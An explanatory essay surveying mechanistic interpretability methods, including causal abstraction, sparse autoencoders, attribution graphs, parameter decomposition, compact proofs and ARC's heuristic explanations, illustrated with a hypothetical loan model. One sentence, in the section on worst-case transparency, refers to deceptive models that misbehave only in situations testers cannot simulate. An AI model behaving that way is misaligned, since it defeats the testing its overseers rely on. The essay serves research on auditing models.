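Three circuits are perfect on ordinary inputs. Only one of them describes the whole network, but choosing the smallest circuit rules it out and leaves the other two tied. No preference that treats A and B alike can break the tie.

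Interventions show that the circuit containing only B is incomplete. Forcing A to 1 when X is 0, which is an interchange intervention with X = 1 as the source, changes the output, but this circuit predicts no change. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would also reject either node alone. But whoever designed these tests already knew there were two pathways. In a large network, backup pathways may become active only in some contexts, so researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal them.

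### Restricting the map to linear functions

The theorem depends on unrestricted maps, so one obvious remedy is to forbid complicated ones. This assumes something about how the network stores information, and if the assumption is wrong, the search may miss a variable that the network uses. Linear maps have often worked. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used them to find causal variables in language models, for tasks including arithmetic, game playing and factual recall. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored such a variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks can.

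*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. It used an invented grammar rule in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb ("the man is") and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("the woman are"). A language model contains a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can connect these two directions even though there is no reason for the model to do so.

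Suppose one coordinate, d, is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. Another, s, makes the verb plural when it is positive, and it equals −2 for every singular subject. A reversible linear map gives new coordinates u = d and w = s − 2d. A sentence about a man has u = −1 and w = 0. Swapping in u = 1 from a sentence about a woman and converting back gives s = w + 2u = 2, so the verb becomes plural. The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the connection between them comes only from the map.

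Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two directions separate the inputs and outputs cleanly enough. In their experiments, a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates was enough to make the invented grammar rule look real in Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters.

The second case is more worrying because the proposed algorithm is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and an interpretability benchmark suggests that models do this by tracking whether the ones digits carry. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly more flexible map could align the model with this carry variable, which rotations could not do.

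Sutter and colleagues then changed the activations in the two coordinates and recorded the model's answers. The direction that separated inputs by carry was perpendicular to the one that shifted the answer by ten. For ordinary singular and plural agreement, which the model does perform, the corresponding directions lined up. Removing both coordinates from the Llama model lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs. Back-up components could have hidden some of the damage, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model adds without using the two coordinates.

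Pure rotations were less effective in both tasks, which makes them a safer choice, but a similar theorem with stricter conditions implies that they can also produce misleading matches. An examiner could therefore find a convincing match between a loan model and the rule "foreign birthplace raises the risk score" by combining a direction that separates applicants by birthplace with an unrelated direction that raises the score.

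### Explaining new behaviour

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem but argue that a network does implement every algorithm that matches it under some map, because a researcher can use the match to control the network. But an implemented algorithm need not be a good explanation. People rarely want to understand only how the network behaves on inputs already tested, so a good explanation should help them predict what it will do on new inputs or after further training.

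Their example is a child who has solved the pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares the two relations, the same method should work with arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. A match that depends on an elaborate map gives no reason to expect the method to work on new inputs like this. Some evidence suggests that simpler matches do better. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

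Testing on new inputs would have exposed the flexible maps that failed on unfamiliar names, but not necessarily the parasite features, whose maps worked on sentences and sums that the search had not seen. If subjects separate cleanly by gender, a map that relies on that separation will work on new subjects too.

More interventions can help only if they are of a different kind. When at least one explanation fits the network exactly, adding tests can only reduce the number that fit. The 2025 theorem already covers every combination of interchange interventions on the algorithm's variables, so more of these swaps cannot rule out an unrestricted map. Ablation was more informative for addition because, unlike the swaps, it tested whether the model needed the coordinates.

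### Random networks and uncertainty

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights. If k out of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). With 20 random networks, the p-value is just below 0.05 if none of them scores as well as the trained one.

The paper tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 randomised copies at any layer. Another probe estimated the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations for their names. The model's input embeddings already explained about 45% of the variation,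 so much of the apparent map of the world was present before the first layer. The final layers still did significantly better than random ones.

The same comparison discredits the 100% scores that flexible maps got on the indirect object task, since random models scored just as high. It is less useful for deciding which algorithm a trained model uses. A parasite feature relies on directions the model learned, such as the one that controls verbs, so a random network might well score lower and the false match would go undetected.

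More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions it should answer, what forms it may take and how they measure errors, and report the uncertainty. Interchange intervention accuracy fits this scheme because it is one minus the average error over random swaps, but papers usually report it as a single number, without an uncertainty range. If 95 of 100 swaps succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses evaluations of this kind that stay valid no matter when the tester stops collecting data.

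Narrower error bars don't help researchers choose between two incompatible algorithms that both score 100%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* advises reporting every explanation that fits. For the two-node network without interventions, a researcher should report that either pathway suffices, not that A is the mechanism. A researcher who believes that each network has one true algorithm has even more reason to ask whether the evidence can single it out. *Position* (2026) calls for authors to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, for example that swapping activations does not switch on a normally dormant pathway.

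### Treating several explanations as equivalent

Some explanations that look different may not be worth distinguishing. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition lets them ask whether two networks use the same algorithm without specifying the algorithm.

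To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 0 if its own variants are always closer and 1 if they are closer only half the time, since the activations then don't distinguish the two networks.

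Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting networks. On the indirect object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored high within each family and averaged 0.13 across families, which agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

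The method could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one that uses the same algorithm. But it still has the earlier difficulties, because it compares activations using linear maps and, on pretrained models, relies on someone having found the right circuit. A high score also doesn't identify the shared algorithm, so the developer of the loan model still wouldn't know whether the model computes a ratio of debt to income or adds two penalties.

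## From one behaviour to the whole model

Even if the developer shows that the loan model divides debt by income, the examiner doesn't know whether some other part of the model works out an applicant's birthplace from their address. Circuits and matched algorithms each describe one behaviour that a researcher chose in advance. To rule out a use of birthplace that nobody thought to look for, someone has to account for the whole model.

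### Whether something exists anywhere in a model

*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means picking a piece of a model and understanding it, such as working out what a particular attention head does. Worst-case transparency means answering questions about the entire model, such as whether X exists anywhere in it. A best-case claim has the form P(c), where c is a named component. A worst-case claim quantifies over all the components, as in ∃x P(x), "some component has property P", or its denial, ∀x ¬P(x), "no component has property P".

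The quantifier matters because finding one component that infers birthplace proves that the model does so, while proving that it doesn't requires searching the whole model. If a search covers 80% of the model and finds nothing, the other 20% could still infer birthplace. Hubinger adds that the behaviour might come from interactions between parts that a researcher already understands individually. Testing more inputs would not settle the question either, because the deceptive models that most worried him might misbehave only in situations that testers cannot simulate.

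One way to reach a worst-case answer is to understand more and more pieces until none are left. Hubinger thought this was possible, but expected that training models to be transparent throughout would be easier. A commenter on his post found the names confusing and proposed "partial" and "comprehensive" interpretability, which fit better because the distinction is about coverage. The commenter also doubted that partial progress would help much with the hard problems of comprehensive interpretability. Solving those would first require a way to find parts of the network that affect the rest only through a limited channel, so that researchers could rule out every other interaction.

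### Why explanations of single outputs don't add up

Correct explanations of individual decisions can combine into a wrong explanation of the whole model. Suppose part A of a loan model raises everyone's risk score by 2, part B lowers it by 2 for homeowners only, and part C computes the rest of the score. For a homeowner, A and B cancel, so C alone reproduces the score. For a tenant, A and C reproduce it. Combining the two explanations gives A and C, which is right for the tenant but 2 points too high for the homeowner, because neither explanation includes B.

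*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a stricter standard. A list of important parts is acceptable only if the output stays the same whichever of the other parts the researcher removes. The homeowner's explanation must therefore include both A and B, because removing either one alone changes the score. Explanations that meet this standard can be combined more safely.

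### Rewriting activations as features

To cover more of a model, researchers need better units than neurons, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h:

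z = f(Wh + c), ĥ = b + Dz

Each column of D is a direction, which researchers call a feature. Training typically minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|. The first term penalises errors, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, such as DNA sequences or legal documents.

A transcoder has a similar structure but predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. It can therefore take the block's place, which produces a replacement model with more readable steps.

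Both methods leave a remainder, which for an autoencoder is e = h − ĥ. Some of it is probably concepts that the autoencoder was too small to learn. Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length, so the error is far from random noise. The unpredictable half seemed to contain fewer unlearned features, yet it caused a proportional share of the increase in the model's loss. A larger autoencoder might therefore never account for all of the remainder.

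Comparing autoencoders by the size of their errors can also mislead. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that the error is easier to reduce when an autoencoder has more features. In the extreme case, an autoencoder with one feature for every input would give a perfect reconstruction without explaining anything.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, warns against treating an inactive feature as proof that a concept is absent. Specific features can take over part of a general one, leaving, for example, a feature for American cities that doesn't activate for New York or Los Angeles. The survey also explains that a researcher who changes z to z′ and inserts b + Dz′ into the model deletes the remainder, e, so the result mixes the effects of two changes. Inserting h + D(z′ − z)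 instead keeps e and changes only the feature.

### What "95% of the loss recovered" leaves out

Researchers often judge a reconstruction by its effect on the model's loss, which for a language model is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct next token. They splice the reconstruction into the model, as *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes, and measure the loss on ordinary text. They then report the share of the loss recovered, as for causal scrubbing:

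loss recovered = (L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L)

where L is the original loss, Lᵣ is the loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is the loss under some much cruder replacement. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses zero ablation for L₀. This can do enormous damage, and the larger L₀ is, the better the percentage looks.

Bushnaq and colleagues report a more demanding figure called pretraining compute recovered. It is the share of the original model's training compute that had been used when its loss equalled Lᵣ. Their small model has a final loss of 2.71. The table lists four of their results and adds the loss recovered for two values of L₀. The first, 5.31, is assumed for illustration. The second, 10.83, is the loss from giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability.

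| Loss after substitution | Pretraining compute recovered | Loss recovered if L₀ = 5.31 | Loss recovered if L₀ = 10.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 2.84 | 26.9% | 95.0% | 98.4% |
| 2.94 | 11.8% | 91.2% | 97.2% |
| 3.02 | 8.0% | 88.1% | 96.2% |

A substitution that recovers 95% of the loss can thus leave the model no better than it was after 27% of its training compute. The two percentages differ because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later. The last 73% of the compute lowered this model's loss by only 0.13, but developers paid for it because the late improvements matter to them.

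The average also doesn't show how the extra loss is distributed across tokens. If the extra 0.13 is spread evenly over all tokens, the probability of each correct token drops by about 12%. If it is all concentrated on one token in twenty, the probability of those tokens drops by about 93%. A substitute with a high score could therefore be missing a mechanism that the model rarely uses. Pretraining compute recovered has the same weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues also caution that comparing it between models assumes that developers trained both about equally efficiently.

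### Attribution graphs

Anthropic has used replacement models to trace how a model arrives at an output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The researchers first ran the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks in an 18-layer language model. With the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original half the time on prompts where the original was correct but less than 80% confident.

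That is too inaccurate for explaining individual outputs, so they correct the replacement separately for each prompt. At every layer they add back what the replacement misses, and they fix the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, but only because they built it to do so.

An attribution graph shows the steps in this corrected model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the errors. The weight of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times a fixed connection strength, and the weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its input. Error nodes affect other nodes but have no incoming edges, so a researcher tracing an output backwards has to stop at one.

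Two scores measure how much the error nodes matter, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, weighted by the node's influence. It measures coverage and is unrelated to circuit completeness. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels entirely through features.

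Suppose every node on a three-step path from a token to the output gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from errors. The completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is only 0.8³, or about 0.51, because an error at any step breaks the path. Longer paths therefore lower the replacement score, which probably explains much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders. On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders.

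Both scores describe the replacement model, which may not work the way the original does. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change to the activations in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. They found better agreement when they tested specific mechanisms.

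In one such test, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found features for Texas on the path to the answer. When they suppressed these features in the original model and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, though they also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that works alongside this step.

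Successes like this are a minority. Lindsey and colleagues, who developed the method, informally estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even these findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the failures have known causes. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they cannot explain why a model attended to the right option in a multiple-choice question, which is the interesting part of answering it. In another case, Claude refused a request for malware that a user had disguised with scrambled spelling. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what triggered the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

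Combining graphs from many prompts is also difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had divided the concept among more specific features. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues from five organisations later reproduced many of the original findings on smaller models. In their joint report, they describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. They also warn about relying on output fidelity. Further training brought a GPT-2 replacement model's outputs closer to the original's, but its replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

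### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. It requires the parts of an explanation to add up to the model's full weights. A single part containing all the weights would satisfy this, so the first method of this kind, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, added two requirements: the model should use as few parts as possible on any one input, and each part should be simple. The method largely succeeded on toy networks but needed a lot of tuning. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept both added requirements.

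Bushnaq and colleagues applied a newer version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix W as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where each product u_c v_cᵀ is a very simple matrix and Δ is whatever remains. A second network estimates how important each part is on each input, from 0 to 1. Training then weakens the unimportant parts, sometimes at random and sometimes in whatever combination does the most damage, and adjusts the decomposition so that the output changes as little as possible.

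The decomposition covers all 24 weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers but leaves out the embeddings. It used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token position. With every part at full strength and Δ removed, the loss was 2.72, so the parts contain nearly everything the model needs. But this does not test whether only about 205 matter at a time. When Bushnaq and colleagues weakened the unimportant parts at random, the loss rose to 2.84. When they kept only the parts with an importance above 0.5, it was 3.02, which corresponds to 8% of the original training compute.

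Deliberately harmful combinations did much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. It was 0.83 after a 20-step search for a harmful combination and 25.3 after 160 steps. They argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but accept that the decomposition is not at all robust to the longer search. A part with low estimated importance may therefore still matter in some combination.

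The method handles attention layers, which transcoders usually don't cover. Bushnaq and colleagues also used it to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. It needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same loss, but this advantage disappeared when they trained both methods for the same objective. In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they call the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, though they have yet to show this on a large model.

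### Coverage of large models

OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, replacing the activations at a single layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction made GPT-4 perform like a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. This was the only other such figure they knew of in 2026.

Ameisen and colleagues covered every layer of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a transcoder that had 30 million features and an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. Their transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and a lower error of 11.5%. Neither error figure includes attention or measures how many of the features anyone understands.

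More recent measurements on open models often cover only one layer at a time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma's 26 layers. In the main comparison, a fully trained autoencoder explained about 85% of the variance in the activations.

### Random features and repeated runs

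Good scores for reconstruction and readability don't prove that the model learned the features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features scored similarly to features from trained models, both on reconstruction and on how well automatically written labels described them.

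Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead. They set either its feature directions or the weights that decide when each feature is active to random values and did not train them, or they let the directions move only slightly from a random start. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.79 for reconstruction, compared with 0.85 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for readability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

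These results undermine the use of these scores as proof that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. They do not show that autoencoder features are meaningless, because the partly random versions still learned something. With the directions fixed, for example, training could still adjust when each feature was active.

A test on artificial data supports this more directly. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. If autoencoders trained on real models have the same bias, a rarely used mechanism would most likely be in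 the part of the model they miss.

TopK keeps a fixed number of features active, and it recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common. But the researchers had set that number to the true average, and nobody knows the right number for a real model. In a different synthetic experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of active features rose from 20 to 50.

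If features belong to the model, a second autoencoder trained from a different random start should find them again. The versions whose directions could move only slightly give a reason to doubt that it would. Each direction stayed within about 37 degrees of its starting point, and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. So two such autoencoders with evenly spread random starts would share almost no features, yet both could score well. Korznikov and colleagues observed that ordinary autoencoders' directions also stay near their starting points, and they cite work by Paulo and Belrose, among others, on how sensitive autoencoders are to the random start.

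*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that similar performance does not guarantee reproducible features. In one comparison, an autoencoder trained on a hundredth of the data recovered 97.2% of the loss, while the one trained on all of it recovered 96.7%.

Features that recur across runs are a safer starting point, but Lamsiyah and colleagues note that recurrence does not establish what a feature means. Comparing runs also does little to show that a model lacks some piece of information. An examiner who finds no birthplace feature in one autoencoder could train several more, and the information might still be in the remainder of every one.

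## Brevity, proof and prediction as tests of understanding

An examiner with a copy of the loan model's weights would have a perfectly faithful and complete description of the model but would still not understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this a reversal of the usual position in science. Physicists observe a system and look for the mathematics that describes it, while interpretability researchers have the exact mathematics and run experiments to find out what it means.

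An explanation therefore has to do something that a copy of the model can't. Researchers have suggested that it should be shorter than the model, shorten a proof about the model, or let someone predict what the model does without running it.

### Counting bits

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. On their view, people understand a set of observations when they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. Description length is the number of bits in that description.

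Suppose the loan model takes 16 yes-or-no facts about an applicant. A table of its decisions needs one bit for each of the 2¹⁶ possible applicants, or 65,536 bits. If only three of the facts matter, we can name them at 4 bits each and list the decisions for their eight combinations in another 8 bits, which gives a 20-bit explanation. If this rule is wrong about 100 applicants, we can correct it with a list of exceptions at 16 bits each, which brings the total to 1,620 bits. Errors and length are now both measured in bits, so we can tell whether extra detail is worth adding. A refinement that adds 50 bits and removes ten exceptions shortens the total by 110 bits.

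Other measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) contrasts description length with parsimony, which counts the things an explanation mentions. Researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by parsimony, since they count active features. Suppose one autoencoder describes an activation vector with 20 of its 16,384 features, and another uses 18 of its 1,048,576. The second is more parsimonious, but identifying each of its features takes 20 bits, compared with 14 for the first. If each feature's strength takes another 8 bits, the first description takes 440 bits and the second 504. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length gave researchers a principled way to choose the number of features and avoided unwanted feature splitting. Using description length did not settle whether the features affect what the model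 does.

A short description can still be useless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously make anything easier to understand. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, gives AlphaZero as a more troubling example. This network, which learned board games without any training data from people, has a very short description in principle: the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. Someone could use these to reproduce the exact network, but they would have to repeat all of its training and still wouldn't know how it chooses a move. A measure of how good an explanation is should therefore count the work needed to get an answer from the explanation, as well as its length.

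### How understanding shortens a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) count that work in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP blocks, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the models got 99.92% of inputs right. The researchers then tried to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. Such a proof covers every input but guarantees only the average accuracy, whereas each of the guaranteed feature sets discussed earlier concerns a single applicant.

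Each proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. The other is a record of the calculation for one model's weights. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The longest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and requires no understanding of the model. To shorten it, the researchers had to know how the model works. They found that each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies the attention it gets from the attention head by about 3.4, so 43 gets about 41 times as much attention as 40. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output, and their order hardly matters.

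One shortcut uses the fact that an attention head computes a weighted average. If the model is right about certain simple lists, it must also be right about mixtures of them. To cover the list 5, 20, 43, 31, it is enough to check lists that contain 43, end in 31 and otherwise contain only 5s or only 20s. A still shorter proof uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. It groups all sufficiently small numbers together and assumes the worst case for the group.

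| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without regrouping terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening it by another factor of 16 lowers the bound by 25 points, because a proof has to use the worst case for anything it doesn't track. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another part subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. Together they always contribute 0, but a proof that finds the lowest value of each part separately gets 0 − 10 = −10. Gross and colleagues avoided some of this loss by putting terms that depend on the same number into the same part before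 treating the parts separately, which raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

The bounds also depend on how faithful the explanation is to the model. Proofs that relied on the simple attention pattern generally gave tighter bounds for those of the 151 models that followed it more closely, even though the proofs were equally long. This is an advantage over tests in which an explanation can score well by luck, because a false simplification can only lower the bound.

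The same pessimism is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. The researchers had a good simple approximation of the attention calculation as a whole. When they instead approximated each matrix in it separately, the individual errors were small, but the worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Suppose a network contains 10,000 unrelated errors of 0.001, each as likely to be positive as negative. Their sum will typically be around 0.1, but a proof has to allow for 10 unless it can rule out that they all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

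They also found no way to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and they learned nothing qualitatively new about the models from the proofs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that extending the method to much larger models is an open problem. For now, compact proofs are more useful for comparing explanations of toy models than for guaranteeing anything about a model that a bank would use.

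### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) helped fund this work but concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) compares the problem to the digits of π. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits to be 0, though nobody has proved it, because nobody has found a pattern that would make 0 more or less common. A heuristic explanation likewise gives a best estimate that assumes the network has no relevant structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and the estimate changes if someone points out more. For one of the models that find the largest of four numbers, ARC's heuristic estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

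ARC judges these explanations by surprise accounting. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. An explanation's total surprise is the surprise in the explanation itself (how many things had to work out for no apparent reason) plus the surprise that remains once we accept it.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but its output is TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as one result of a coin flip, or one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise drops to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits.

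| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that one half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other, so one of them must be TRUE. This explanation is also a proof, though the method doesn't require one. The second pattern is barely worth the bits it uses until it is combined with the third, so a researcher who stopped at the first sign of diminishing returns would miss the real explanation. The bit count also depends on what a typical circuit is assumed to look like. If OR gates were much more common than AND gates, noticing an OR gate would use less than a bit.

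ARC uses surprise accounting to define full understanding. An explanation qualifies if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. If training had in effect picked one network out of a million, the limit would be about 20 bits. A copy of the weights normally fails because it contains more bits than training had to fix. A lookup table can pass if the network has only memorised facts and no shorter explanation exists.

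### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters for other researchers to explain. The center's *AlgZoo* describes three that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest network has ten parameters and handles lists of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive, where the coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in different regions of the input. In the regions that matter most, the two coefficients are equal to within one part in 2,048. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which was very close to the measured rate and would have taken tens of thousands of test runs to estimate. The explanation takes 14 bits to check the signs and sizes of weights, 4 to check which coefficient is larger in four regions,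 and 22 for the near-equality in two others. ARC considers the total of 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation in training, and so counts the network as fully understood.

The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers found that some of its 16 hidden neurons track the largest number seen so far, leaving out one entry. Comparing that maximum with the overall maximum shows whether the omitted entry was the largest. The researchers used this idea to build by hand a network that is 99% accurate.

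Alignment Research Center researchers call their explanation incomplete, although many interpretability researchers would be pleased with that result. Their reasons are that they worked out only five of the 16 neurons and couldn't use what they knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy well. The handmade network shows that the idea can solve the task, but not that the trained network, which has fewer neurons, solves it that way.

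### Working out the average without running the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has increasingly used a standard that is easier to work with than surprise. An explanation should allow an algorithm to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that every network has such an explanation, whose length need only be proportional to the number of weights.

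The algorithm may run the network on some inputs, but it may not assume that untested inputs behave the same way. Suppose its initial estimate of the average is 0, and it then tests 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. Unless the explanation contains a reason for this, the algorithm must estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, whereas random sampling would give 1. To rule out explanations that simply state the average, the conjecture requires good answers to randomly chosen questions about the same network.

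In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of some networks with random weights without running them on any inputs. For example, suppose a neuron computes max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2. The algorithm does a similar calculation layer by layer, tracking averages, how neurons vary together and departures from a normal distribution.

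In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat random testing by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than random testing. The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With a similar amount of computation, random testing allows 5,695 runs, too few to give a reliable estimate for an event that happens once in half a million. The method's estimates for such events had a relative error below 30%. An examiner worried about rare failures would find this more useful than a better estimate of average accuracy.

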